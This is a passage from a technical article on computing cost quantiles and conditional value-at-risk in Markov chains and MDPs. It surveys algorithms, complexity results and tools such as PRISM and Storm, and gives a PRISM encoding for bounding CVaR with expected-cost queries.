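Pmax>0.9 [ F{"cost"}<=B "goal" ]
```

This is the inner part of the formula, and an outer part declares B as the unknown. The smallest B is the existential quantile with `Pmax` and the universal quantile with `Pmin`, which are 10 and 40 for the robot.

The code prints a warning that the search may never end if users write `>=` instead of `>`. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at a cost of 1 per toss until it gets heads. It finishes with probability 1, but within a budget of b the probability is only 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. With the threshold "at least 1", the check without a budget limit succeeds, but the search then runs forever because no finite budget reaches probability 1. Using `>` avoids this, because if the probability without a budget limit is above the threshold, some finite budget is enough to exceed it too.

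VaR uses "at least" rather than "above", so the strict quantile can differ from it. The strict quantile is never lower than the VaR, so any upper limit on it also holds for the VaR. A user who needs the exact VaR at 0.9 can ask for a probability above 0.8999. For the robot this gives 4, which is correct because no budget has a probability above 0.8999 and below 0.9.

If the user requests sound results, the code accounts for numerical error before it decides whether a budget is large enough. With a single cost and an absolute precision of ε, it uses an error bound of (r + 1) · ε on the probability for a budget of r, because errors can build up over the r + 1 budgets from 0 to r. If the resulting interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold, the code accepts the decision. Otherwise it divides ε by 10 and restarts the computation.

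Suppose the user asks for a probability above 0.900001 and the precision is 10⁻⁶. At a budget of 4, the interval is 0.9 ± 0.000005, which contains the threshold. After one restart, the interval narrows to 0.9 ± 0.0000005, which lies below the threshold, so the code rejects the budget and tries 5. It eventually returns 10. Apart from rounding errors, a quantile that passes this check is exact, because the possible answers are discrete and the code has decided correctly for each of them.

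A threshold of 0.9 equals the true value at budgets from 4 to 9, so only exact arithmetic can settle the comparison. The code supports exact arithmetic for models whose probabilities are exact fractions. If the user doesn't request sound results, the code compares the computed value directly with the threshold, and a tiny error could change the answer from 10 to 4.

Storm's quantile code also accepts only probabilities, so it cannot find the smallest budget at which an expected value passes a threshold. Baier and colleagues give algorithms for such expectation quantiles, but their experiments cover only probabilities. Storm rejects quantile formulas that set both a lower and an upper limit on the same cost, and it accepts "at most" and "at least" limits but not "less than" or "more than".

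If a formula contains several unknown budgets, the answer is a set of combinations. Suppose the safe route takes 3 minutes and the risky route takes 5 minutes if the road is clear and longer otherwise. For a probability above 0.8, the smallest sufficient combinations are a cost of 10 with 3 minutes and a cost of 4 with 5 minutes. If one unknown is an upper limit and another is a lower limit, such as the energy a robot may use and the number of deliveries it must make, Storm gives a warning that the search is not guaranteed to end.

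### Why large numbers make the problem hard

For thresholds of 0 and 1, Ummels and Baier found an algorithm, similar to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, that takes polynomial time however large the costs are. The goal starts with a budget of 0, and the algorithm repeatedly takes the smallest budget it has not yet processed and finds the states that can reach the goal with it. The algorithm depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. In the existential query for probability 1, the clear road gets a budget of 4 and the start gets 10, because the safe route is certain to succeed. In the universal version, the start gets a budget only after the blocked road gets its budget of 40.

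For thresholds between 0 and 1, no comparably fast algorithm is known. Ummels and Baier proved an upper limit on how far the search may have to go. Let n be the number of states, c the highest single cost, m the largest denominator of a transition probability, p the threshold, and q the highest probability of finishing without a budget. If p is below q, the existential quantile is at most

k · n · c · mⁿ, where k = max(1, −⌊ln(q − p)⌋).

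For the robot, where n = 4, c = 40, m = 10 and q = 1, a threshold of 0.95 gives k = 3 and a limit of 4.8 million, while the actual quantile is 10. The limit proves that the search ends, but it grows exponentially with the number of states and is far too high to be useful for predicting running time.

They found a similar limit for universal quantiles, except when the requirement is "at least p" and p is exactly the lowest probability of ever finishing. In that case, the quantile can be arbitrarily large, even in a model with six states and no single cost above 1. A model builder can create such a case by accident because round thresholds often equal round probabilities.

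Even when the budget b is known, the budget-by-budget method takes time roughly proportional to b, so a budget with one more digit takes about ten times as long. The method is therefore pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the numbers themselves but exponential in their number of digits. Randour and colleagues report a proof by Haase and Kiefer that this is essentially the best possible for MDPs. Deciding whether some policy finishes within b with a given probability is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

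Haase and Kiefer's result belongs to a more general question, the cost problem, which allows any logical combination of limits on the total cost, such as "at most 4, or between 10 and 12". The counter handles these combinations too, because the modeller only has to mark the acceptable final values. *Computing quantiles in Markov chains with multi-dimensional costs* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2017) addresses the case of several costs.

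Markov chains are somewhat easier. Ummels and Baier first split every cost into steps of 1. To spend exactly 2r, a run must then spend r and spend r again from wherever it is, so they can double the budget in a single calculation. Twenty doublings take the budget from 1 to more than a million, and a binary search then finds the quantile. The splitting makes the method slow if single costs are very high. An earlier proof that the problem is NP-hard makes it unlikely that anyone will find a method whose time depends only on the number of digits.

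A modeller can often scale the costs down. All of the robot's costs are even, so halving them changes only the unit and leaves 21 budgets to check (0 to 20) instead of 41 (0 to 40). If the costs have no common divisor greater than 1, the modeller can round each one up to a multiple of a larger unit. This never lowers the cost of a run, so the computed quantile is at least as high as the true one. The overestimate can be as large as one unit per step, so rounding is a bad choice for long runs with many small costs.

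### Several budgets for one policy

A percentile query checks whether a single policy can meet several requirements at once, each with its own cost, budget, goal and probability. The robot's risk curve from the second section has this form. It limits the probability of a cost above 12 to 0.2 and the probability of a cost above 20 to 0.05. If the robot takes the risky route with probability p, each of these events has probability 0.1p, so the robot meets both limits when p is at most 0.5. Among these policies, the fair coin toss has the lowest expected cost, 8.8.

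Randour and colleagues give an example with budgets for both time and money. A commuter wants to arrive within 40 minutes with probability at least 0.8, and to spend at most 10 dollars with probability at least 0.5. The taxi arrives in 10 minutes with probability 0.99 but is too expensive. The bus costs 3 dollars and takes 30 minutes, but it departs with probability only 0.7, which is below the required 0.8. The commuter can meet both requirements by trying the bus once and taking a taxi if it does not depart. They then arrive within 40 minutes with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.997, and spend at most 10 dollars with probability 0.7.

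This policy needs memory to track whether the commuter has already tried the bus. A policy without memory can also succeed by choosing the bus with probability 0.6 and the taxi with probability 0.4 each time. In general, percentile queries can require both memory and random choices.

Randour and colleagues answer such a query by adding a counter for each cost and then checking whether a single policy can reach every set of acceptable final states with the required probability. This takes exponential time in general, but only pseudo-polynomial time if all the limits concern the same cost and goal, as in the risk curve. With several costs that can be negative as well as positive, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every such query.

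They also study how to combine a strict worst-case limit with an expected value. A second commuter can cycle to work in exactly 45 minutes, drive in 33 minutes on average, or try the train. The car takes 71 minutes one time in ten, and the train can be late any number of times in a row. If the journey must never take more than 60 minutes, the best plan is to try the train and go home for the bicycle after three delays, which takes at most 58 minutes and 37.34 on average. Minimising the average alone or checking a strict limit alone takes polynomial time, but the combined problem is NP-hard. The algorithm uses the cost counter to remove every action that could break the limit, then minimises the expected cost over the remaining actions.

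## Algorithms for conditional value-at-risk

A quantile algorithm finds the cost at which the tail begins. For the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a checker must also compute the average cost of the runs in the tail. It can do these tasks one after the other in a Markov chain, but in an MDP they interfere, because a policy that lowers the cost at which the tail begins can also make the costs within the tail much higher.

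### A formula for Markov chains

Meggendorfer starts with a chain in which every step costs 1 until the run reaches the goal. Let N_n be the probability that a run has not reached the goal after n steps. The VaR at level α is the smallest n with N_n ≤ 1 − α. Let p_n(s) be the probability of being in state s after n steps, and e(s) the expected number of steps from s to the goal. Then

E_n = Σ_s p_n(s) · e(s)

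is the expected number of steps still to come after step n, where finished runs count as 0.

The runs that are still going after n steps are exactly those that cost more than n. Their average cost is n + E_n / N_n, and they make up a fraction N_n of all runs. The tail is a fraction 1 − α, so runs that cost exactly n fill the remainder. With n equal to the VaR, this gives

CVaR_α = [ N_n · (n + E_n / N_n) + (1 − α − N_n) · n ] / (1 − α) = n + E_n / (1 − α).

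The robot tosses a coin until it gets heads, and each toss costs 1. The probability that it is still tossing after n tosses is 2⁻ⁿ, which first drops below 0.1 at n = 4. If it is still tossing then, it needs two more tosses on average, so the expected cost beyond 4 is E₄ = 0.0625 × 2 = 0.125. The CVaR at level 0.9 is therefore 4 + 0.125 / 0.1 = 5.25.

If actions have different costs, n is a cost instead of a number of steps, and E_n is the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds n. On the risky route, the cost exceeds 4 by 36 with probability 0.1, so E₄ = 3.6. This gives the expression 4 + 3.6 / (1 − α) in the second section.

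At most a fraction 1 − α of the runs are unfinished at the VaR, so an error of at most 10⁻⁶ in every e(s) changes the CVaR by at most 10⁻⁶, even after the formula divides by 1 − α. Interval iteration can provide such bounds on e(s). Rounding errors in the probabilities p_n(s) are a bigger problem, because the formula multiplies them by e(s) / (1 − α).

The search for n takes the most computation. The VaR can grow exponentially with the number of states, and Meggendorfer proves a tight bound proportional to −log(1 − α) · |S| · p⁻|S|, where |S| is the number of states and p the smallest transition probability. The corridor with 19 doors on each side has only 41 states, but its VaR at level 0.9 is about 3.6 million steps. A checker can speed up the search by repeatedly squaring the transition matrix, which doubles the number of steps each time. In the corridor, 22 squarings are enough to pass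 the VaR, and a binary search then finds it. This works well for small chains, but for a chain with a million states, repeated squaring could fill a matrix with a trillion entries.

### Computing the whole distribution

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues compute the full cost distribution of a Markov chain, from which a user can obtain the mean, the VaR, the CVaR or the most likely cost. Their algorithm keeps a list of pairs of a state and the cost so far, with the probability of each pair. At every step, it moves the probabilities along the transitions. It stops when the total probability of the runs still undecided is at most ε, which the user chooses.

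The algorithm first uses a graph search to find the states from which the goal is unreachable, then assigns infinite cost to runs that reach them. If a robot breaks down permanently with probability 0.0009, its VaR at level 0.9 can still be finite, but its CVaR is infinite at every level.

The stopping rule guarantees that each probability in the distribution is within ε of the true one, but it doesn't bound the error in the CVaR, because a very unlikely outcome can have a very large cost. Suppose the risky route leads into a swamp with probability 10⁻⁶. Each step there costs 1, and the robot gets out with probability 10⁻⁸ per step, so the average cost of entering the swamp is 100 million. With ε = 10⁻⁵, which Elsayed-Aly and colleagues used in several experiments, the algorithm stops after two steps and records the swamp at a cost of 1. It computes a CVaR of 40 at level 0.9. The true value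 is about 1,040, because the swamp adds 10⁻⁶ × 10⁸ / 0.1 = 1,000.

Two methods close this gap. If no run can cost more than M, the missing runs add at most ε · M / (1 − α) to the conditional value-at-risk. Otherwise, the checker can compute the expected remaining cost of the undecided states, as in Meggendorfer's formula, and include it.

The forward computation handles large chains when the costs take few different values. A leader-election protocol with 12 million states took 9 seconds, and a contract-signing protocol with 9.6 million states took 1 second. A self-stabilising ring of processes with only about 130,000 states, but 130 million transitions, took 2,369 seconds.

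### Why choices make the problem harder

Ordinary value iteration fails for CVaR at a fixed level. In the example from the second section, the customer cancels the job with probability 0.5 at no cost. If a confirmed job always costs 10, the CVaR at level 0.5 is 10 both at the start and after confirmation. If a confirmed job instead costs 10 or 0 with equal probability, the CVaR after confirmation is still 10, but the CVaR at the start is 0.25 × 10 / 0.5 = 5. The successors have the same CVaRs in both models, so those values alone cannot determine the CVaR at the start.

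The worst half of outcomes in this example consists of all the confirmed jobs and none of the cancelled ones. The value needed for a confirmed job is therefore its mean, which is 10 in one model and 5 in the other. In general, the runs in the tail are divided among the successors, and each successor needs a CVaR at its own level. Meggendorfer points out that this division depends on the whole policy. Even a decision in a state unreachable from the current one can change it, because that decision affects which runs belong to the tail.

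The best policy may also need a very large memory. In Meggendorfer's example, runs reach a decision in batches, one every few steps, each containing a tiny fraction of the runs still waiting. The decision is between a safe action and a gamble that is slightly quicker on average but sometimes much slower. The choice doesn't matter for early batches, because their runs finish before the VaR either way. Late batches lie entirely in the tail, where only the average matters, so the gamble is better. For one batch in between, the gamble's lucky runs would fall outside the tail and its unlucky ones inside it, so the safe action is better. To recognise that batch, the policy must count up to a number that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

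Minimising the VaR first and the tail average afterwards doesn't work either. At level 0.9 this would select the risky route, whose CVaR is four times that of the safe route.

### Two exact algorithms

Both of Meggendorfer's algorithms for MDPs rely on the fact that once the accumulated cost has passed the VaR, only the expected remaining cost matters when choosing actions. A checker can compute that expectation beforehand with standard methods, so the algorithms only have to determine how to act up to the VaR. Since the VaR of the best policy is unknown, both try one value of n for it after another.

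The linear-programming version writes out the MDP up to cost n, in effect adding a cost counter. Its variables are the probabilities of being in each state with each accumulated cost and taking each action there. The constraints require that:

- the probability that flows into each state also flows out of it, in the proportions that the transitions fix;
- the run finishes at a cost of at most n with probability at least α;
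- the run finishes at a cost of at most n − 1 with probability at most α.

The program minimises the expected excess E over n, and n + E / (1 − α) is then the lowest CVaR for this guess. The same program can also minimise the expected cost under a limit on CVaR. If the robot's CVaR at level 0.9 may be at most 25, it minimises its expected cost by tossing a fair coin to choose between the routes, which gives an expected cost of 8.8.

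Meggendorfer's value iteration stores a set of pairs (p, E), instead of a single number, for each state and cost bound n. A pair belongs to the set if some policy finishes within cost n with probability at least p and has an expected excess over n of at most E. The pairs form a convex polygon, so the checker only needs to store its corners. To compute a state's polygon, the checker adds up the successors' polygons for each action, weighted by their probabilities and with n reduced by the action's cost. It then takes the convex hull of the results for all actions. The lowest E at p = α is a candidate for the CVaR.

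For the robot at level 0.9, the calculation goes as follows:

| n | Safe route (p, E) | Risky route (p, E) | Lowest CVaR for this n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | (0, 7.6) | none, p is too low |
| 4 | (0, 6) | (0.9, 3.6) | 4 + 3.6 / 0.1 = 40 |
| 9 | (0, 1) | (0.9, 3.1) | 9 + 3.1 / 0.1 = 40 |
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0.9, 3) | 10 + 0 / 0.1 = 10 |

Both algorithms stop when n exceeds the best CVaR found so far. A policy's CVaR is never below its VaR, so a policy whose VaR exceeds that value cannot improve the result. For the robot, the search ends after n = 10, and the best CVaR is 10. The same polygons can be used for other levels. At level 0.8, the row for n = 4 gives 4 + 3.6 / 0.2 = 22, the CVaR of the risky route.

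The number of guesses is roughly the lowest CVaR, which can be exponential in the size of the model. If the lowest CVaR is polynomial in that size, the linear-programming method takes polynomial time. Meggendorfer conjectures that no algorithm can avoid exponential time in general, but this has not been proved. He also conjectures that the best policy never needs to choose at random. This second conjecture follows from the minimum formula in the next section, because the best policy for a fixed budget is deterministic.

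The proofs assume that every action before the goal has a positive cost. Zero-cost actions, such as the robot's decision to take the risky route, must first be merged with the actions that follow them. Meggendorfer says this is possible but technically complicated.

### How large a model the exact algorithms can handle

Meggendorfer tested both algorithms at level 0.9 with a Java prototype on an ordinary desktop processor, with memory limited to 10 GB. The grid models describe a robot that must reach its charging station while a janitor wanders through part of the area. FireWire and WLAN are communication protocols from the standard benchmarks. Every action has a cost of 1.

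| Model | States | Mean | CVaR | Time for the mean alone | Value iteration | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 2 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 2 s | 11 s | 2,373 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | 15 s | 221 s | over 1 hour |
| WLAN | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | 1 s | 1 s | out of memory |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | 3 s | 3 s | out of memory |

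Value iteration is the more practical of the two, but the 3 seconds for FireWire may give too favourable an impression. FireWire's CVaR is only 0.8 above its mean, so nearly all runs in the tail cost about the same and there is little to trade off. The largest grid has less than a tenth as many states but took 70 times as long. There are no results for models with millions of states.

In another test, a system moves along a line and can gamble on doubling its position. Meggendorfer varied the tail fraction down to 10⁻⁶, and value iteration performed well. After enough steps, a single policy was best for every trade-off, so most polygons had only one corner and each step took little computation.

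The algorithms are exact in theory, but how rounding errors affect the prototype's results is an open question that Meggendorfer lists as future work. He also found that merging nearby corners saves time, and he suspects, but has not proved, that the resulting error can be bounded.

### Costs that do not accumulate

The exponential search is unnecessary if costs don't add up along a run. *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2018) studies weighted reachability, where the cost of a run depends only on the first target state it reaches. The robot's trip fits if the modeller replaces the goal with three goal states, which cost 4, 10 and 40. The VaR must then be one of these three numbers, so the checker solves three linear programs, none of which needs a cost counter. In general, the checker tries at most one guess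 per target state, and the method takes polynomial time.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer also cover the long-run average cost per step, or mean payoff, again in polynomial time. Here the CVaR describes the averages of whole runs. Suppose the robot repeats its trip forever and always takes the risky route. In practically every run, the road is blocked on one trip in ten, so the average cost is 7.6 per trip and the CVaR is 7.6 at every level. A limit on this CVaR guards against ending up permanently in a bad part of the model, such as a region where every later trip has a high cost, but not against a single disastrous trip.

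For a single limit on CVaR, some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal in both settings. If the policy must also meet a limit on expected cost, it may need to randomize, and for the long-run average it may also need one bit of memory.

Choosing between two policies at random can give a higher CVaR than either policy alone. With a fair coin toss, by contrast, the expected cost is the average of the two policies' expected costs. At level 0.4, each of the robot's routes has a CVaR of 10. A fair coin toss between them gives a cost of 40 with probability 0.05, 10 with probability 0.5 and 4 otherwise, so the CVaR is (0.05 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.05 × 4) / 0.6 = 12. The highest CVaR, about 12.2, occurs when the robot takes the risky route with probability 4/9. A limit of 11 therefore holds for both deterministic policies but not for every policy, so verifying a CVaR limit for all policies requires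 considering randomised ones too.

Because mixing can raise the CVaR, checking several CVaR limits at once is much harder than checking several limits on expected cost. A CVaR limit can force the policy to choose one of two actions instead of mixing them. Křetínský and Meggendorfer use these forced choices to represent true and false in a logical formula, and conclude that the problem is NP-hard even if all the limits concern CVaR. A specification with a separate CVaR limit for each of many people has this form. For weighted reachability with a fixed number of costs, the problem can still be solved in polynomial time. For the long-run average, the known algorithms need polynomial memory if the limits concern CVaR and expected cost, and exponential memory if VaR limits are added.

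Křetínský and Meggendorfer don't report an implementation, so under the labels of the first section these results are theory only.

### A prototype based on PRISM

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues extended PRISM with queries about the whole cost distribution, which they call distributional model checking. A user can ask for the lowest CVaR of the cost until the robot has visited one place and then another. For an MDP, the program works in four steps:

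1. It chooses a set of evenly spaced risk budgets between 0 and a maximum cost.
2. It makes one copy of the MDP for each budget. An action subtracts its cost from the remaining budget and moves the run to the copy for the result, rounded down to the next budget in the set.
3. In every state of every copy, it looks for the action that minimises the expected excess over the remaining budget. To do this, it stores an approximate cost distribution for each state and updates it from those of the successors.
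4. It compares the distributions for all starting budgets and keeps the policy with the lowest CVaR.

Each stored distribution has a fixed number of points, called atoms. In the categorical version, the atoms lie at fixed, evenly spaced costs, and the program adjusts their probabilities. If they lie at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the usual method divides the probability of a cost of 4 between 0 and 10. For the risky route, this leaves the mean unchanged but raises the CVaR at level 0.8 from 22 to 25. In the quantile version, all atoms have the same probability, and the program adjusts their costs. With only four atoms, all of them would lie at a cost of 4, and the blocked road would disappear from the distribution. The experiments used many more atoms, but an event can still disappear if its probability is small compared with that of one atom.

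Elsayed-Aly and colleagues prove a lemma that the CVaR of the policy found exceeds the lowest possible CVaR by an amount proportional to the distance between neighbouring risk budgets, so a finer set of budgets leads to the optimal policy in the limit. The lemma doesn't give the size of this excess for a particular model. The proof in their extended version accounts for only one rounding of the budget, whose effect it bounds by the distance between budgets divided by 1 − α, but a run may round the budget at every step. The lemma also leaves out errors from the atoms and from stopping the iteration at a threshold that comes with no guarantee.

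Repeated rounding can use up the budget much too early. In one experiment, a robot has to complete a mission with limited energy, and the budgets are spaced 10 apart. If a move costs 1, rounding down takes 10 off the remaining budget. A budget of 380 is then used up after 38 moves, which cost only 38 in total, and after that the program only minimises the expected cost.

The user can partly fix this by separately evaluating the policy the program finds, using the forward computation for Markov chains. With a bound on the missing cost, the result shows that some policy achieves this CVaR, but not that the policy is optimal.

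The betting game shows most clearly what the method can do. A player starts with 5 units of money and bets in ten rounds, winning with probability 0.7, losing with probability 0.25 and hitting a jackpot with probability 0.05. The cost is 100 minus the final amount. The model needs one copy for each of 101 budgets, which increases its size from about 890 states to 90,000, and the calculation takes 36 seconds. Minimising the CVaR instead of the mean lowers the CVaR from 98.0 to 92.2 but raises the mean cost from 61.9 to 85.3. The player who minimises the mean ends up with 38.1 units on average and 2.0 in the bad cases. The player who minimises the CVaR ends up with 14.7 on average and 7.8 in the bad cases, which is still more than the initial 5.

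| Model | States with budgets | Time | CVaR when minimising the mean | CVaR when minimising CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 90,000 | 36 s | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Treasure hunt at sea | 120,000 | 72 s | 474.6 | 458.6 |
| Robot with limited energy | 1.3 million | 2.6 hours | 382.0 | 380.9 |
| Drone surveillance | 1.7 million | 39 minutes | 168.8 | 169.1 |
| Grid with obstacles | 2.3 million | 4.2 hours | 479.2 | 478.4 |

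The gains on the three large models are tiny. For the drone, the forward computation gives a CVaR of 169.6 for the baseline policy. The cautious policy lowers this by about 0.5 but raises the mean from 124.1 to 134.9. The reported CVaR rises only because the approximate distribution underestimates the baseline value. On the obstacle grid, the reported improvement is 0.8, while the reported CVaRs are off by about 2%, or nearly 10. Coarse budgets may be one reason for the small gains, or these models may offer little opportunity to reduce the tail.

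Compared with Meggendorfer's exact value iteration, the prototype handles models more than ten times larger, counting the copies, and accepts more complex tasks, but it does not guarantee that the policy is optimal.

Elsayed-Aly and colleagues offer their code as a separate download on PRISM's website. Neither this extension nor Meggendorfer's program appears to have become part of a PRISM or Storm release, and neither PRISM nor Storm is known to have a CVaR query. Such a query could exist without being advertised, as Storm's poorly documented quantile code does. On the available evidence, only research prototypes compute the CVaR of accumulated cost.

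### A popular method that gives answers that are too good

Many researchers in reinforcement learning have used a different approach, which Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone proposed in 2015. It adds the current risk level to the state instead of the accumulated cost. The level lies between 0 and 1, so a fixed grid can cover the range however high the costs are. Elsayed-Aly and colleagues report that the method took over two hours on an MDP with about 3,000 states. More seriously, Hau, Delage and colleagues proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) that it can return the wrong value and a suboptimal policy, however fine the grid.

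The method builds on a formula that is correct for a fixed policy. The CVaR at the start is the highest weighted average of the successors' CVaRs over all the ways the bad runs could divide among them, with each successor's level adjusted to its share. The error arises when the program also optimizes the action, because it chooses the best one separately for each possible division, whereas a policy must commit to one action before the worst division is known.

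The robot illustrates the difference. Suppose that on half of all days it has a fixed task that costs 7, and on the other half it makes its usual trip. We want the lowest possible CVaR at level 0.5. Let x be the share of trips among the worst half of days. If the robot takes the safe route, the weighted average is 10x + 7(1 − x) = 7 + 3x, which has a maximum of 10 at x = 1. If it takes the risky route, the average is 10.6 − 3x for x of at least 0.1, and the maximum is 10.3, at x = 0.1. The lowest possible CVaR is therefore 10.

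The flawed method takes the lower of 7 + 3x and 10.6 − 3x for every x and then finds the maximum, which is 8.8 at x = 0.6, where the two lines cross. A designer with a CVaR limit of 9 would conclude that some policy meets it, although none does. Any error is an underestimate, because choosing an action for each division separately can only lower the result. The method can therefore make a safety specification appear achievable when it is not.

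Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that inherited the problem, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suspect that the problem went unnoticed because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar decomposition is correct for VaR, even when the program searches for the best policy. The problem does not affect methods that track the accumulated cost, including both of Meggendorfer's algorithms and the PRISM-based prototype.

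Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, looked for the cause of the failure by studying how to evaluate policies that use the current risk level as their memory. The calculation updates this level during a run, and the policy chooses its actions accordingly. Updates at different points can rest on incompatible assumptions about which runs are the bad ones, and the calculated value is then better than the policy's true CVaR. They also give an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for all starting levels, so training one policy and adjusting its caution afterwards, as users had hoped to do, can be suboptimal. They recommend training a separate policy for each level, as the methods based on accumulated cost already do.

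Another way to avoid the difficulty is to change the quantity. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) considers robots that know only how likely they are to be in each state. It applies CVaR to the cost of each step under this uncertainty and adds up the expected values. This gives an ordinary expected-cost problem, so existing planning algorithms and their guarantees apply unchanged.

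However, the sum of these one-step values can differ greatly from the CVaR of the total. If the robot has to set out without seeing whether the road is blocked, the step along the road has a CVaR of 40 at level 0.9. In the original model, the robot learns the state of the road before it incurs the cost, so each step's cost is certain and equals its CVaR. The risky route then gets a value of 7.6, which is its expected cost. A planner that minimises this quantity would choose the risky route at every level α, although one trip in ten costs 40.

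## Checking a conditional value-at-risk limit with expected-cost queries

Neither PRISM nor Storm is known to have a CVaR query, but a user can still use either tool to prove that the CVaR stays below a limit under every policy. The user adds a cost counter to the model and queries an expected cost, which both tools can bound soundly.

### A formula with a free threshold

The method rests on a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced for choosing financial portfolios:

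CVaR_α(X) = min over b of [ b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / (1 − α) ].

Here b is a threshold, and the excess max(X − b, 0) is the part of the cost above it. On the robot's risky route at level 0.8, a threshold of 4 gives 4 + 3.6 / 0.2 = 22, which is the CVaR. A threshold of 10 gives 10 + 3 / 0.2 = 25, which is too high.

For any threshold b, the result is at least the CVaR. Every cost x is at most b + max(x − b, 0), so the average cost over the worst fraction 1 − α of runs is at most b plus the average excess above b in those runs. That average excess is at most E[max(X − b, 0)] / (1 − α), because the tail cannot contain more excess than the whole distribution. If b is the VaR, both inequalities become equalities, because every cost in the tail is at least b and no run outside the tail costs more than b.

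Rockafellar and Uryasev first assumed continuous distributions, but the accumulated cost in a Markov model takes discrete values. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers discrete distributions, and Howlett and Piantadosi prove the formula directly in *A note on conditional value at risk (CVaR)* (2007).

In an MDP, the same threshold can serve for all policies at once. Let E_max(b) be the largest expected excess over b under any policy. Then

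h(b) = b + E_max(b) / (1 − α)

is at least as high as the CVaR of every policy. If h(b) is at most the limit for a single b, the limit holds universally.

### The encoding in PRISM

Several researchers have reduced CVaR to expected cost in this way to find good policies. Xia and Glynn (2022) report in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* that Bäuerle and Ott did so in 2011 for discounted costs, using an ordinary MDP on a larger state space for each threshold. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) describes CVaR control the same way. In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) use the idea to apply ordinary learning algorithms to a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The PRISM version below is derived from the formula and is not a documented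 feature of the tool.

The modeller first adds a counter `c` for the cost so far, which stops at the threshold `B`. A new cost structure then charges each action only for the part of its cost that takes the total above `B`:

```
mdp

const int B;   // threshold b

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  c : [0..B] init 0;   // cost so far, stops at B
  [safe]    s=0 -> (s'=3) & (c'=min(c+10,B));
  [risky]   s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
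  [clear]   s=1 -> (s'=3) & (c'=min(c+4,B));
  [blocked] s=2 -> (s'=3) & (c'=min(c+40,B));
  [done]    s=3 -> true;
endmodule

rewards "excess"
  [safe]    true : max(c+10-B,0);
  [clear]   true : max(c+4-B,0);
  [blocked] true : max(c+40-B,0);
endrewards

label "goal" = s=3;
```

In the cost structure, `c` is the counter's value before the action. An action of cost w raises the counter by min(c + w, B) − c, and the rest of w counts as excess. At the end of a run with total cost X, the counter is at min(X, B), so the total excess is X − min(X, B) = max(X − B, 0). The excess from each action is never negative, as PRISM requires.

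The query for the largest expected excess is:

```
R{"excess"}max=? [ F "goal" ]
```

With `B=7`, the query returns 3.3, so at level 0.8 every policy has a CVaR of at most 7 + 3.3 / 0.2 = 23.5. PRISM accepts arithmetic around a query, so adding `B +` before it and `/ 0.2` after it gives the bound directly. To check a CVaR limit of 25, the user can run `R{"excess"}<=3.6 [ F "goal" ]`, because (25 − 7) × 0.2 = 3.6. The result is true, so the limit holds for every policy. With `B=4`, the check fails because the expected excess may be at most 4.2 but reaches 6. This failure doesn't refute the limit; it only means that 4 is a bad threshold.

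The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the expected cost, so the query needs a sound method such as interval iteration. Dividing by 1 − α also magnifies any error. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the expected excess becomes 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the bound at level 0.8, and 0.001 at level 0.999. Rockafellar and Uryasev suggest multiplying the whole expression by 1 − α when 1 − α is small, as the comparison with 3.6 does.

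### Size of the enlarged model

If the original model has |S| states, the new one has at most |S| · (b + 1). For the robot with a threshold of 7, this bound is 32 states, of which only five are reachable. The counter needs no separate value for costs above b, because a run that has cost exactly b and a run that has cost more incur the same further charges.

The model's size depends on the threshold b, not on the highest possible cost, so the model would be no larger if the blocked road cost 4,000 instead of 40. A user who accepts a looser bound can also use a smaller model. At b = 0, the model needs no counter, and the bound is the largest expected cost divided by 1 − α. For the robot this is 10 / 0.2 = 50, so an ordinary expected-cost query on the original model is enough to prove any CVaR limit of 50 or more.

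A single run can also cover all whole-number thresholds up to B. If the robot starts with the counter at c instead of 0, it can spend only B − c before the charges begin, so the result is the expected excess over B − c. The modeller removes the two initial values from the declarations and adds `init s=0 endinit`, which makes every value of the counter a possible start. This query then lists the results:

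```
filter(printall, R{"excess"}max=? [ F "goal" ], s=0)
```

With `B=10`, the state with c = 3 has value 3.3, which corresponds to threshold 7, and the state with c = 6 has value 6, which corresponds to threshold 4. The model has at most 44 states.

### The worst policy chooses at random

The table gives b + E[max(X − b, 0)] / 0.2 for each route. For a fixed threshold b, choosing between the routes at random gives a weighted average of their two values, so h(b) is the higher value.

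| Threshold b | Always safe | Always risky | Bound for every policy, h(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 38 | 50 |
| 4 | 34 | 22 | 34 |
| 20/3 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 |
| 7 | 22 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The lowest bound is 70/3, or about 23.33, at b = 20/3. The counter takes only whole numbers, so it stops at 7, the next one above b. Each action of cost w adds max(c + w − b, 0) − max(c − b, 0) to the excess, where the second term removes the excess already counted for earlier actions. Both routes then have an expected excess of 10/3.

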